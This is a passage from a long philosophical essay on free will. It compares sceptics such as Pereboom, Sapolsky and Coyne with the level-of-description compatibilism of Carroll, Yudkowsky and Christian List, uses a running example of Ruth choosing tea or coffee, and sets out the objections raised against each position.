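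Other compatibilists say that Plum may be responsible even in the first case. Michael McKenna reverses the argument, starting with the ordinary deterministic case, where he thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, that person should also be undecided about the button case. Pereboom replies that an undecided person should be open to further considerations, and that the manipulation cases provide them. Much therefore depends on which case one finds clearer. Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions isn't irrational.

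The survey also contains evidence against Pereboom's explanation of the cases. In one example, manipulators replace a sweet-natured woman's values with a killer's while she sleeps. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out, and she kills the first. Many people would still hesitate to blame her, although nothing determined her decision. The sudden replacement of someone's values, rather than determinism, may be what troubles people about manipulation, and ordinary upbringings involve nothing like it. This is a problem for Pereboom's argument against compatibilism, but less of one for his scepticism, since he doesn't think indeterminism would make people responsible either.

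Pereboom gives separate arguments against libertarianism. If chance alone decides between the shopper's two options, nothing about the shopper settles which one they take. Timothy O'Connor believes people are fundamental causes. If so, the shopper might settle it, but Caruso reports that Pereboom thinks this view can't be reconciled with our best physical theories. Pereboom's scepticism therefore depends partly on physics, unlike Strawson's.

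### Biology and biography

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, adds biological detail to Strawson's regress in his book *Determined* (2023). He explains an action by starting with the neurons that were active a second earlier. He then goes back to the person's hormones that day, the experiences that had reshaped their brain over previous months, their adolescence and childhood, conditions in the womb, their genes and the culture their ancestors created. Each stage grew out of earlier ones, and the person did not choose the earliest. He challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron, or a brain, that produced a behaviour independently of all this history.

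Much of this evidence shows that a hormone or a hard childhood makes some behaviour more likely. Even a long list of such influences does not prove that together they determine every act. Most compatibilists would also reject the challenge, because they don't think free will requires a neuron that fires independently of its history. The detail Sapolsky adds does make it harder to think that people create their own character.

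Individual histories can have a similar effect. In *Existential Physics*, Hossenfelder (2022) describes Lisa Montgomery, whom the United States executed in 2021 for strangling a pregnant woman and cutting the baby from her womb. According to Montgomery's lawyers, her mother abused her from childhood, and her stepfather and his friends regularly raped her from the age of thirteen. In prison, doctors diagnosed her with psychosis and a brain injury, among other conditions. Hossenfelder expects these facts to change most readers' minds about Montgomery. A compatibilist can agree and say that what happened to Montgomery damaged her ability to control herself in a way that most people's histories do not.

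In *Sean Carroll on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), Coyne discusses a man who downloaded child pornography after a brain tumour changed his personality. He argues that the tumour took away no more freedom than genes and environment take from anyone else, because nobody who commits this crime could have done otherwise. This follows from determinism if freedom means being able to do otherwise after exactly the same past. But a tumour can impair a person's ability to respond to reasons, while a normal upbringing helps to create it. Anyone who thinks this ability matters for blame still has grounds for treating the tumour differently from a normal upbringing.

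The writer Sam Harris bases his argument on the experience of choosing. In his book *Free Will* (2012), he describes having coffee one morning and asks why he didn't have tea. He wanted coffee more, but he didn't choose that preference and can't explain it. He also cites Benjamin Libet's experiments on brain activity before conscious decisions. Ruth could say more about her reasons than Harris could about his, but he would point out that she didn't choose to find them convincing. That seems correct, but it shows that she lacked free will only if she must choose the thoughts behind a choice for it to be hers. This requirement is close to Strawson's second step.

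### What sceptics keep

None of these sceptics thinks that people should stop making decisions. Hossenfelder says that deciding means evaluating options and producing a result, which brains do whether or not determinism is true. Coyne still talks about choice because the alternatives are awkward. Harris distinguishes determinism from fatalism and insists that effort makes a difference.

Pereboom gives the most detailed account of how someone could believe in determinism and still deliberate rationally. As Caruso explains it, Ruth must meet two conditions. First, she must not be certain which drink she will ask for, or believe that anything she regards as settled rules either one out. Second, she must believe that if she judged tea best after thinking it over, she would normally ask for tea as a result. The second condition deals with Peter van Inwagen's example of a man in a room with two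 doors who knows that one is locked, but not which. He is uncertain which door he will leave by, but he can't sensibly deliberate about it because he doesn't believe that judging a door best would get him through it.

Scepticism about free will has drawbacks. Pereboom concedes that if determinism leaves people no alternatives, it is a mistake to tell them that they ought not to have done what they did, if "ought" is meant as a demand. He keeps a weaker "ought", which recommends a way of acting in future and may help to bring it about. Strawson says in an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where*, that he can't really accept that free will is impossible, although he thinks philosophers can prove it with complete certainty.

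The sceptics reject retribution but still think society may protect itself from offenders. Coyne would have experts decide how to treat offenders based on the danger they pose to others, their chance of reoffending and the deterrent effect. Caruso compares detaining dangerous people to quarantining people with an infectious disease, who may have done nothing wrong. Hossenfelder thinks that when we ask whether someone could have acted differently, we are really estimating whether they will do it again. By this reasoning, there is little point in being angry with a friend who is late because of a flat tyre. But people also blame the dead, who can't do anything again, so this can't be all that blame involves.

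### Whether anyone needed the missing power

Daniel Dennett, who defended compatibilism until his death in 2024, thought that sceptics ask for a kind of free will that nobody has reason to want. He wrote *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), and among these varieties he included the ability to foresee and avoid harm, to control oneself and to change one's mind for good reasons. People have these abilities to different degrees, and they can have them in a deterministic world. On this view, people can have free will even though they do not create themselves from nothing.

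In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson says that people who reply this way are asking who needs the "ultimate" in ultimate responsibility. He answers that ordinary people do, because it is central to how they think about guilt and justice. There is some evidence that they at least reject determinism. Hossenfelder cites a study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues in which 82% of participants in the United States, 85% in India, 77% in Colombia and 65% in Hong Kong thought that the universe is indeterministic and that the past does not completely cause human decisions. The study doesn't show that ordinary blame depends on this belief, or that people would have to abandon blame if the belief were false.

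Dennett and Caruso debated the question in their book *Just Deserts* (2021). Dennett defended deserved punishment partly on the grounds that people benefit from living under rules with penalties. Caruso replied that this does not establish basic desert, which has to hold regardless of benefits. Both points seem right. Dennett can keep the practice of holding people responsible, but he has not justified basic desert, which is the kind the sceptics deny and which he didn't think was worth defending.

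The dispute is therefore partly about words, though Hossenfelder denies this. She told a reader of her 2014 post that "nothing, including you, can influence your future", and he objected that he obviously could in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, her statement contradicts her own view that decisions have consequences and that it matters how they turn out. It is easier to defend if she means only that nobody can change what the laws and the past determine, or control what is random.

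### The charge of self-defeat

The physicist George Ellis raises a different objection in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), that science requires people to choose between theories based on evidence and coherence. If nobody can make such choices, he argues, nobody can responsibly assess any theory, including the theory that there is no free will. Footnotes2Plato's *physics and consciousness* (2019) similarly argues against Hossenfelder that physics always presupposes a mind that can observe and reflect.

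Hossenfelder replies that science requires only that the universe contain regularities and that someone, or some computer, can detect them. It makes no difference whether the beginning of the universe already determined how the detectors would be set. This explains how a creature whose thoughts are determined could arrive at true theories. Ellis could object that it doesn't explain how the creature could be rational in accepting them. The sceptics can answer that Plum's reasoning responds to reasons in all four of Pereboom's cases, and that a scientist's could respond to evidence in the same way. She would be no more rational if exactly the same evidence and reasoning could just as easily have led her to the opposite conclusion.

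Ellis also tells a story about the physicist Anton Zeilinger, who grew tired of a man arguing that nobody has free will and slapped him. When the man demanded to know why, Zeilinger answered that the question was not legitimate on the man's own theory. But a sceptic can ask why Zeilinger slapped him, because he wants an explanation, and can ask him not to do it again, although he can't consistently claim that Zeilinger deserves to suffer for it.

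Ellis's objection is more serious if he means that evidence cannot affect a brain whose particles determine everything it does. The scientist's belief would then be true only by luck, however carefully she seemed to reason. But compatibilists would face this problem as much as sceptics, since both think that reasons affect what people believe and do.

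## Carroll's reply: choice belongs to a higher level of description

Sean Carroll agrees with the sceptics that the particles in Ruth's brain obey the laws of physics and that she cannot override those laws, but he still thinks she chose tea. In *Free Will Is as Real as Baseball*, Carroll (2011) argues that choice can belong to a theory of people as temperature belongs to the theory of gases, and that neither has to appear in a description of particles to be real.

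We can describe the air in a room by listing what every molecule is doing, or by giving its temperature and pressure. The list is more fundamental because molecular descriptions work in more circumstances. No single molecule has a temperature, but Carroll thinks it would be silly to conclude that temperature isn't real. Baseball doesn't appear in the Standard Model of particle physics either. Nobody would want to describe a game by giving the quantum state of every particle in the players, the bat and the ball, though in principle one could.

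Carroll therefore asks whether the best theory of human beings includes free choice. In 2011 he suspected it does, but said the matter wasn't settled and he might change his mind. The theory he has in mind treats people as rational agents who gather information, understand consequences and make decisions. Criminal courts already use something like it when they ask whether a defendant had the mental capacity to know better. For Carroll, it doesn't matter whether the laws of physics are deterministic, since a theory of people could include choices either way.

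A higher-level theory can even have features that the lower-level laws seem to rule out. The known microscopic laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet milk mixes into tea and never separates out again. Physicists explain this by adding to the laws the fact that the universe began with very low entropy (a measure of disorder). Carroll uses this as a model for fitting free will to physics in his blog post *Philosophy, Physics, and How It All Fits Together* (2013). He also thinks the two cases are connected. Low entropy in the past makes records and memories possible, so we treat the past as settled, while we have no records of the future and treat it as something we can influence.

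The comparison shows that two levels of description can seem to conflict without contradicting each other. But physicists can explain in detail how irreversible mixing comes from reversible collisions, and the comparison provides no such explanation for choice, so the conflict over choice may still be real.

### Changing vocabulary in the middle of a sentence

Carroll thinks that much of the puzzle comes from mixing two ways of talking. In the 2016 Preposterous Universe post that contains the causal box argument, he gives the example of someone who says that they tried to find the will power to resist another slice of pizza, but their atoms obeyed the Standard Model, so what could they do? Will power belongs to the description of people, and the description of atoms includes neither people nor pizza. Carroll makes the same point about choosing a shirt in Big Think's *3 free will arguments,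 explained by physicist Sean Carroll*. Deciding to do whatever his atoms want doesn't help him, because "my atoms have no wants".

He also distinguishes causes from implications. If he swings his elbow and knocks over a glass of wine, the swing causes the fall, and both events belong to the same level of description. The state of Ruth's particles implies that she wants to sleep, but in Carroll's usage it doesn't cause the wish. Her wish causes her request without pushing her particles around, just as a nail's solidity matters when a hammer hits it, though solidity is not an extra force on the atoms.

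This is a good answer to the person with the pizza, but a careful sceptic can avoid the mistake. She can say that the earlier state of the world and the laws fix how Ruth's particles move, and that these movements imply that Ruth asks for tea. Carroll accepts implications between levels, so he can't object to her vocabulary. He could only deny that this implies anything about Ruth's freedom.

Some arguments for scepticism about free will do not mention particles. Strawson's regress and Pereboom's story of Professor Plum rely entirely on the vocabulary we use for people, so someone who accepts everything Carroll says about levels still has to answer them.

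### The commuting test

In 2011 Carroll relied on examples to explain what a higher level is. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a formal account. They treat a theory as a set of possible states with a rule for how those states change over time. A microstate, *a*, is a state in the more detailed theory, and a macrostate, *b*, is a state in the less detailed one. A coarse-graining map, Φ, assigns microstates to macrostates, and it usually assigns many microstates to the same macrostate. If E_micro and E_macro are the rules that carry each kind of state forward by a given time, the macro theory emerges from the micro theory when

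Φ(E_micro(*a*)) = E_macro(Φ(*a*))

On the left side of the equation, we let the microstate evolve and then ignore the detail. On the right, we ignore the detail first and then let the macrostate evolve by its own rule. The two operations commute if both orders give the same macrostate. The equation has to hold only where the macro theory applies, and Carroll and Parola allow it to hold approximately or with a certain probability.

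A toy system with two particles shows how the test works. Every second, each particle passes half its energy to the other and loses the rest to its surroundings. If they start with 8 and 4 units, one second later the first has 2 and the other has 4. Let Φ be the instruction to add the two energies.

| Energies at the start | Total | Energies one second later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 12 | 2 and 4 | 6 |
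| 10 and 2 | 12 | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| 8 and 10 | 18 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

The total halves every second, however the particles share it. Someone who knows only that the total is 12 can predict that it will be 6, so this map passes the test. The map fails if Φ instead keeps only the first particle's energy. The first and third rows both start with 8, but one leads to 2 and the other to 5, so no rule that uses only that energy can predict both results.

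A theory can pass the test and still allow only one outcome. In the toy system, each total has exactly one successor. If a deterministic theory of people passed the test, a full description of Ruth's beliefs, wishes and memories would fix that she asks for tea. Both drinks are possible at her level only if the theory of people allows more than one outcome. Carroll and Parola's framework permits this because its rules can be probabilistic. The philosopher Christian List develops the idea that a higher level can be indeterministic when the lower one is not. In *Free Will Is Real*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, he cites Jeremy Butterfield's remark that the dynamics of the two levels need not "mesh".

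### Types of emergence

Carroll and Parola distinguish four types of emergence, numbered 0 to 3. They want to avoid defining emergence as whatever is surprising, since what is surprising depends on the observer.

Type 0 requires only that the map commute with the two rules, and doesn't assume that the micro theory divides the world into parts. Their example is how Newtonian mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics. The quantum state of several particles generally can't be split into a separate state for each one. But when it nearly can, and each particle is confined to a small enough region, the particles' average positions and momenta approximately obey Newton's laws.

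In Type 1, each part of the larger system also consists of a specific local group of smaller parts. Astronomers can predict the Earth's orbit from the position and momentum of its centre of mass and the same data for the other bodies in the solar system, without knowing the state of every atom. Carroll and Parola call Type 1 emergence direct when a short formula gives the macrostate from the microstate, as it does for the density of a fluid. They call it incompressible when the map from microstates to macrostates can't be made much shorter than a list of cases. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. The shortest definition of a glider is close to a list of the cell arrangements that count as one.

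In Type 2, things at the higher level depend on parts scattered throughout the system. A treaty can affect what countries do, but nobody can identify it with one particular collection of particles. Carroll and Parola suggest that mental states may likewise correspond to states of all the neurons together rather than to any local group. They also include under Type 2 the possibility that electrons follow an additional rule inside brains, one that depends on the arrangement of many particles at once. The microstate would still determine everything, even if the rule might look like downward causation. They see no reason in current physics to believe in such a rule.

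Type 3 adds something to the higher level that the microstate doesn't fix, so the same arrangement of particles could correspond to different macrostates. This is close to strong emergence, which Carroll rejects for brains because he thinks known physics already describes how their particles behave. Types 0, 1 and 2 are forms of weak emergence.

### Real patterns

Carroll and Parola use Dennett's idea of "real patterns" to answer a sceptic who accepts all of this but still regards the higher-level states as convenient fictions. Most ways of discarding information about a system make its behaviour impossible to predict, as ignoring the second particle did. When someone can discard nearly all of the information and still predict well, that is a fact about the system and not only about the person predicting. Carroll and Parola think the structures that make this possible deserve to be called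 real.

People seem to pass this test easily. In *Christian List on Free Will and Levels of Reality* (2026), an episode of Carroll's podcast, List points out that he and Carroll had agreed weeks earlier to meet for the recording, and that anyone who knew this could predict that both would turn up. Nobody could have predicted this from their molecules. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour, by attributing beliefs and goals, the intentional stance.

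List thinks Dennett set the standard too low, because a thermostat would count as an agent if it were useful to treat it as one. For List, something is an agent only if we can't explain it adequately without treating it as one. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* bases an argument for free will on this kind of indispensability.

Either standard gives good grounds for believing in wishes and decisions, but neither is enough to establish free will. Luke, who is too afraid of open spaces to choose to go outside, also behaves predictably, in ways his beliefs and feelings explain. His fear is as real a pattern as Ruth's preference for coffee, and it is the reason he isn't free to go out.

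### Yudkowsky on "me" and "physics"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, reached a similar view. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he thinks a person is part of physics, so the two don't compete to determine the future. He suggests that the problem seems hard because people unknowingly picture them as separate causes, which would leave nothing for the person to do if physics determined everything. We can see that fingers, a thumb and a palm make up a hand, so nobody wonders whether the hand or its parts picked up a cup. We can't see atoms making up a person in the same way, so it is harder to stop picturing the person and physics as rivals.

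Yudkowsky also thinks that people need at least some determinism to control anything. If Ruth's wish to sleep didn't reliably affect what she said, she would have less control over her evening. He suggests calling this position "Requiredism".

The comparison with a hand counters the idea of rival causes, but it won't satisfy someone who shares Nagel's worry. We can see how fingers make up a hand, but Nagel's difficulty was that we can't see how events make up someone who acts. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can visualise this, and he thinks it takes constant effort to keep seeing oneself as part of physics.

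In *Dissolving the Question*, written three months earlier, he had asked his readers to describe the mental processes that make people argue about free will, rather than argue about whether people have it. Even a perfect proof that free will is impossible would not explain why people think they have it. He considered the question dissolved only when someone could go through the process step by step, show how each intuition arises, and have no remaining feeling of an unanswered question.

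*Possibility and Could-ness*, also from 2008, gives Yudkowsky's own account of the word "could". He starts with simple planning programs from the early days of artificial intelligence. One such program begins with the current situation and builds up a collection of situations it can reach through some series of actions. If there is a way to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, the program labels Berkeley as reachable before it has settled on a route. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains use a similar label, and that it feels from the inside like "I could do that".

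To compare tea with coffee, Ruth has to treat both as available and work out what would follow from each. She can't consider only the drink she will ask for, because she doesn't know which it is until she has finished. On this account, "could" marks the options that a decision process is still searching, and the process can be deterministic throughout. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed something similar in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), which describes a deterministic mechanism that chooses by using a non-deterministic theory of its options.

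Yudkowsky expands "I could" into "I could if I wanted". A man who will never want to jump off a cliff could jump if he wanted, although it is physically impossible that he will. This is very close to Hobbes and Hume's conditional account, and it has the same problem with Luke's case. Yudkowsky might reply that he is explaining why people say "could", not what makes them free. He would then need another explanation for the difference between Luke and Ruth.

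His account is also an empirical hypothesis about human psychology. *Solution to the free will homework problem* (2019) describes a local discussion group's attempt at the task he had set. The group found an algorithm that would answer "yes" to the question "Could I have eaten a different breakfast?", but they were much less sure that people think that way.

### Coyne's objection

Coyne thinks Carroll has changed the subject. In a 2018 post on Why Evolution Is True, he says Carroll's compatibilism rests only on how people talk. For Coyne, the question is whether someone could have done otherwise at a given moment, and he thinks Carroll, who accepts the laws of physics, has to agree that they couldn't. He has a similar complaint about Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine. In *My article in Skeptic*, Coyne (2026) says Shermer's argument seems to be that we have free will because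 we feel as if we do.

Some of Carroll's own statements are open to the objection. In the Big Think interview, he says you could have acted differently given the information you have about yourself, because that information is compatible with many microscopic arrangements of your brain and body. Coyne can reply that this describes what Ruth doesn't know, and that not knowing how a tossed coin will land doesn't make the coin free either. If the actual arrangement was going to produce the word "tea", her ignorance of it didn't make "coffee" any more possible.

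Carroll can answer that a coin has no wishes and doesn't weigh reasons. That is true, but then Ruth's freedom depends on her wishes and reasons, and her ignorance of her neurons no longer helps explain it. Yudkowsky gives ignorance a better role. Ruth, unlike a coin, has to go through a stage of uncertainty about what she will ask for, because the thinking that ends the uncertainty also produces the request. This explains why the options seem open to her, but it doesn't give Coyne what he asked for, since Yudkowsky says explicitly that possibility is in the mind and not in the world.

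The weakest point in Carroll's position is a concession he makes in the same interview. He imagines a critic who can read his tiny facial expressions and reliably predict what he will do. Asked whether he would still have free will, he answers, "Maybe not." He doesn't expect this to happen, because people are so complex and because chaos and quantum fluctuations limit prediction. But the concession makes a person's free will depend on how well others can predict her. Ruth could lose hers because someone built a better camera, even if nothing about how she thinks had changed. Friends who know her well can often predict what she will drink, and nobody thinks this makes the choice less hers. Carroll could withdraw the concession and say, as many compatibilists would, that she is free because she responds to reasons, whether or not anyone can predict her.

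Carroll may already be moving away from the appeal to ignorance. In the 2026 podcast, he suggested that a coin toss is indeterministic at the level of people because he doesn't know how the coin will land. List objected that this makes the openness sound like a mere lack of information. He said that if the best scientific description of something at its own level is indeterministic, we should accept the indeterminism as real. Carroll replied that he liked this much better. Accepting List's view would give Carroll an answer to Coyne, but the answer would depend on List's argument that possibilities at the level of people are as genuine as those at the level of particles. It would also separate Carroll from Yudkowsky, who thinks that "could" describes our map of the world.

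Coyne's other concern is punishment, where Carroll's appeal to levels of description helps him least. In 2011 Carroll wrote that rational agents who make the wrong decisions deserve to be punished. A theory that describes people as rational agents may predict their behaviour very well and help a court decide whom a penalty could deter, but it doesn't follow that anyone deserves to suffer.

### Nobody has derived a decision

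Physicists don't merely assert that temperature belongs to a higher level. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the formula that connects it to the molecules of a simple gas. In suitable units,

T = ⅓ *m*⟨*v*²⟩

where *m* is the mass of a molecule and ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The formula also comes with a margin of error of about 1/√N for N molecules. For a hundred molecules that is 10%, and for the more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air it is less than one part in a hundred billion. Physicists therefore know what the map is, why it works and when it stops working.

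Nobody can write a comparable formula that takes the state of Ruth's brain and outputs "has decided on tea". Decisions are probably a different kind of case from temperature by Carroll and Parola's own classification, in which temperature is a direct Type 1 property and mental states may be Type 2. Carroll and Parola also say that they don't address when real patterns exist or how to measure them. They explain what it would mean for decisions to emerge from particles without showing that decisions do.

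Carroll's defenders can reply that the lack of a formula is what we should expect. Rizi points out that biological, cognitive and social systems retain traces of their past, which makes their higher-level theories more complicated. Such systems still obey physical laws, but there may be no practicable way to derive their behaviour from the microscopic level. (Carroll and Parola deal with memory by counting it as part of a person's present state, which keeps their equation simple but doesn't make the calculation any easier.)

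List offers a more abstract reason in his conversation with Carroll. Any language has at most as many expressions as there are whole numbers. If a physical system has infinitely many possible microstates, there are more sets of microstates than whole numbers, so most of those sets have no description in the language of physics. Every higher-level property corresponds to some set of microstates. List concludes that it would be an enormous fluke if physics had a description for each property that matters to psychologists. But psychologists also have a limited number of terms, and nobody chose the sets those terms describe at random. The argument therefore shows that a physical definition of deciding might not exist, but not that its absence is very likely.

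These replies make the missing derivation less of a problem for Carroll, but they also weaken his comparison with temperature. Someone who understands how water molecules move can see why water has to boil. Suppose neuroscientists compiled a table pairing every possible state of Ruth's brain with what she has decided. The table might pass the commuting test perfectly, and they could use it to predict what she would order. But they still couldn't learn from it why one of those states amounts to Ruth making up her mind, which is what Nagel found missing.

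## List's reply: open options for agents in a deterministic world

List agrees with Coyne that free will requires a real ability to do otherwise, and he thinks people can have it even if the laws of physics are deterministic. On the podcast he told Carroll that he had drunk coffee that morning and really could have had tea. He meant more than that he would have had tea if he had wanted it. He thinks compatibilists weaken the idea of free will when they settle for that conditional or drop the ability to do otherwise altogether. He calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism". It is libertarian because it requires more than one option to be open at the moment of choice, and compatibilist because it doesn't require chance in physics.

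### Three conditions

On List's account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals in light of its beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control over its actions, meaning that its intentions make the difference to what it does, which they don't in a knee-jerk reflex. List worked out this sense of making a difference with the philosopher Peter Menzies.

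Each condition has its own opponents. Some philosophers think that beliefs and goals belong to a prescientific theory that neuroscience will replace, and so deny that there are intentional agents. Determinism seems to rule out alternative possibilities, and Libet's experiments seem to threaten causal control. List, like Carroll, thinks all these opponents look for free will at the wrong level.

The ease of predicting that List and Carroll would both turn up for their recording supports the belief that they are agents, but it doesn't show that either could have stayed away. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) is inclined to agree with Helen Steward that to act at all is to settle something that was not already settled. When Ruth asks for tea, she settles what her friend will pour. If the state of the world in 1900 had already settled that, Steward thinks Ruth would not be an agent at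 all, let alone a free one.

Steward concludes that agency requires an indeterministic world. List doesn't want the existence of agents to depend on how physicists eventually interpret quantum mechanics. He also doubts that quantum chance would help, since it would give Ruth two possible outcomes but not two options she could choose between.

### Four ways of being undecided

List argues that "possible" means different things at the physical level and at the level of agents. Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics and the complete physical state of the world. An action is agentially possible if it is consistent with the facts about a person described as an agent, and those facts do not determine the microscopic details. He illustrates this with diagrams in which dots represent states and lines represent histories.

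Suppose her brain and surroundings can be in any of four microstates just after her friend's question. In all four, she has heard the question, prefers coffee, knows that it is late and is undecided. Her psychological history up to that moment is also the same.

| Microstate now | Ruth's state now | Next microstate | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Undecided | n₁ | Asks for tea |
| m₂ | Undecided | n₂ | Asks for tea |
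| m₃ | Undecided | n₃ | Asks for coffee |
| m₄ | Undecided | n₄ | Asks for tea |

Each microstate has exactly one successor, so the physics is deterministic. As before, let Φ be the coarse-graining map, with E as the physical law. If the actual microstate is m₁, only one thing can follow, because Φ(E(m₁)) = tea. But the states that can follow "undecided" are

{Φ(E(m)) : Φ(m) = undecided} = {tea, coffee}

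So tea and coffee are both agentially possible for Ruth, although only tea is physically possible. (Carroll and Parola's commuting test can then hold only for probabilities, such as three in four for tea if the microstates are equally likely.)

The model proves that determinism at one level doesn't entail determinism at a higher level, and List's main critics accept this. But the result is easy to obtain. In the earlier example of two particles exchanging energy, someone who recorded only the first particle's energy would find that 8 units could lead to either 2 or 5. Nobody would say that the particle had two options, because the description left out something relevant, the other particle. List therefore needs a reason to think that describing Ruth as undecided doesn't just leave out something relevant too.

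### Why List thinks the openness is real

The reason he gives is that the best explanations of what people do cannot manage without open options. List's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our best explanations of human behaviour describe people as agents who have goals, alternative possibilities and control over their actions. This description is indispensable, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
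2. If something is indispensable to our best explanations and compatible with the rest of science, we have good reason, at least for now, to think it is real.
3. So we have good reason, at least for now, to think that agency, alternative possibilities and control are real.

List's model of levels supports only the claim that open options are compatible with determinism. He also argues that open options are indispensable to explaining actions, which is the same sort of reason physicists have for believing in electrons. He bases this second claim on the form that explanations of actions usually take. We ask why someone voted for one party rather than another, or kept an appointment rather than missing it. List thinks of a person as moving through a decision tree, and if the tree never branched, there would be nothing for such an explanation to explain.

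The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether it would be enough for people to imagine that they have several options. List answers that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from the "consideration set", the smaller number they think about. If options were only imagined, this distinction would make no sense. He also thinks it would be a double standard to accept the possibilities in chemistry and biology as real but not those in psychology.

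The existence of consideration sets shows that an option is more than something a person has in mind, but it doesn't show that the person might really take it. A railway timetable lists trains that a commuter has never thought of catching, and it would be just as useful if her beliefs and wishes determined which one she caught. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, makes a similar point about the social sciences. Their models typically contain a set of options and a rule for choosing among them, and the rule need not involve any indeterminism. This is true even of a model that List helped to develop. An ideal version would predict exactly what a person chooses. If so, social scientists need the menu to include both tea and coffee, but they don't need to suppose that Ruth could ask for either with all the same reasons, which is a serious problem for the first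 premise.

The most common objection is that Ruth's options seem open only because we don't know her microstate. Anyone who knew that it was m₁ would know that she was going to ask for tea. List replies that this merely repeats that the physics is deterministic. Indeterminism at the level of agents means that one agent-level state can be followed by several others, and a fact about microstates can't contradict that. The reply is correct, but it rests on a definition, and the objector can accept the definition and still ask why that kind of indeterminism matters.

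He also describes a hypothetical world, invented with Marcus Pivato, that has infinitely many levels and no bottom one. Its levels alternate between deterministic and indeterministic, so it makes no sense to ask whether the world as a whole is deterministic. This shows that determinism can depend on the level. The example is less reassuring about freedom, because every indeterministic level has a more detailed one beneath it at which the future is already settled.

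In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) disagrees with Carroll and holds that predictable people can still have free will, so a better camera would not take it away. Free will in his sense depends on psychology rather than physics, and he concedes that our best theories of human behaviour would refute it if they turned out to be deterministic.

### The microstate Ruth is actually in

Even if both drinks are agentially possible, Ruth is in only one microstate. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, compare her to a video game player who reaches a point where two next scenes both seem possible. Different strings of code could have produced that point, but the one actually running leads to only one of the scenes. If the player found this out, they argue, she would be right to conclude that she had no real alternative.

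In the model, Ruth asks for coffee only if she is in m₃, and m₃ has a different physical past from m₁. Cyr and Gilley infer that List must allow either the past or the laws to vary when he asks what she can do. Other compatibilists openly accept one of these consequences and try to make it believable, but Cyr and Gilley complain that List accepts one without saying so. Their complaint seems right. List could reply that what Ruth can do depends only on her past as a person, which is the same in all four microstates. But he would then have to explain why the rest of the past doesn't matter. Cyr and Gilley say that an explanation based on the role of options in psychology would be real progress.

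Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022), in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what the formal model represents. They agree that the model is consistent, then consider two interpretations of "undecided". It could stand for the microstates Ruth can't tell apart, but then her freedom is an illusion that comes from ignorance. Or it could stand for her range of choice, but then she must somehow be able, while in m₁, to bring about n₃, the microstate in which she asks for coffee.

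They consider three ways she could do this. She might make m₁ lead to n₃, but n₃ would then have two possible pasts, which the model's version of determinism forbids. She might swap the pasts of n₁ and n₃. Or she might jump from m₁ to m₃, and so into a world with a different history. Nobody thinks people can do any of these things when they order a drink.

Galeazzi and Rendsvig also try to prove the point formally. They add two assumptions to List's model. The first is that exactly one physical state and one agent-level state are actual at any time. The second is that the actual physical state is one of those that make up the actual agent-level state. Since determinism fixes the actual series of physical states, it also fixes what Ruth does, so she can never take the other branches in the diagram.

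However, their formal definition is too strong, because it counts the actual course of events as open only if there are two different actual histories. Every world has only one, even if its laws involve chance. The argument is better without the definition. In a world with chance, the actual microstate may leave more than one continuation possible, whereas in List's deterministic world it never does.

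Galeazzi and Rendsvig think that nobody can yet tell whether free will and determinism are compatible, because nobody can translate between the language of physics and the language of agency. They illustrate this with a Danish sentence that means Sofia is unmarried and an Italian sentence that means she is married. A reader who knows only one of the languages can't tell that the sentences conflict.

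This would be a good reason to suspend judgement if we had no idea how the two levels were related. But physicalists accept supervenience, so they believe that microstates determine a decision to have tea, even if they don't know which microstates make it up. Galeazzi and Rendsvig assumed no more than this in their own argument against List.

### Machines that could have done otherwise

If Ruth could have asked for coffee because some of the microstates that count as "undecided" lead to coffee, many simple devices could have done otherwise too. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, describes a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light if it hits the surrounding surface. Tiny variations that nobody controls determine which happens. If the red light has just come on, then by List's standard the green light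 could have come on instead, because the machine's visible state beforehand was consistent with either result.

Wright thinks this is the wrong thing to say about that particular firing. If a detector had measured the atom's velocity and shown that it was going to pass through the slit, we would no longer say that the green light could come on. He uses the example to support an argument about people. Someone in London thinks on Friday night that they could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but they stay at home. Wright argues:

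1. If determinism is true, the atoms of their body could not have been anywhere else on Saturday.
2. If those atoms could not have been anywhere else, their body could not have been anywhere else.
3. If their body could not have been anywhere else, they could not have done otherwise.
4. So if determinism is true, they could not have done otherwise.

List would reject the second premise, because it moves from what is possible given the exact microstate to what is possible for a person. Wright expects this reply and answers it with the slit machine, where a physical measurement plainly seems to affect what we should say about the lights. The example is less decisive than he thinks. If a reliable oracle told us the outcome of a truly random process, we would also stop saying that it could go the other way, so our reaction to the detector may come partly from knowing the result. But unlike the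 oracle, the detector reveals a state of the atom that, together with the laws, rules out the green light.

List can't easily deny that the machine is open, since he told Carroll that a coin toss is really indeterministic at its own level. But in the same conversation he said that free will also requires agency and causal control, which a coin lacks. He further distinguishes the randomness of a coin toss from the indeterminism of a person who has options. Having an option is different from having a certain probability of taking it.

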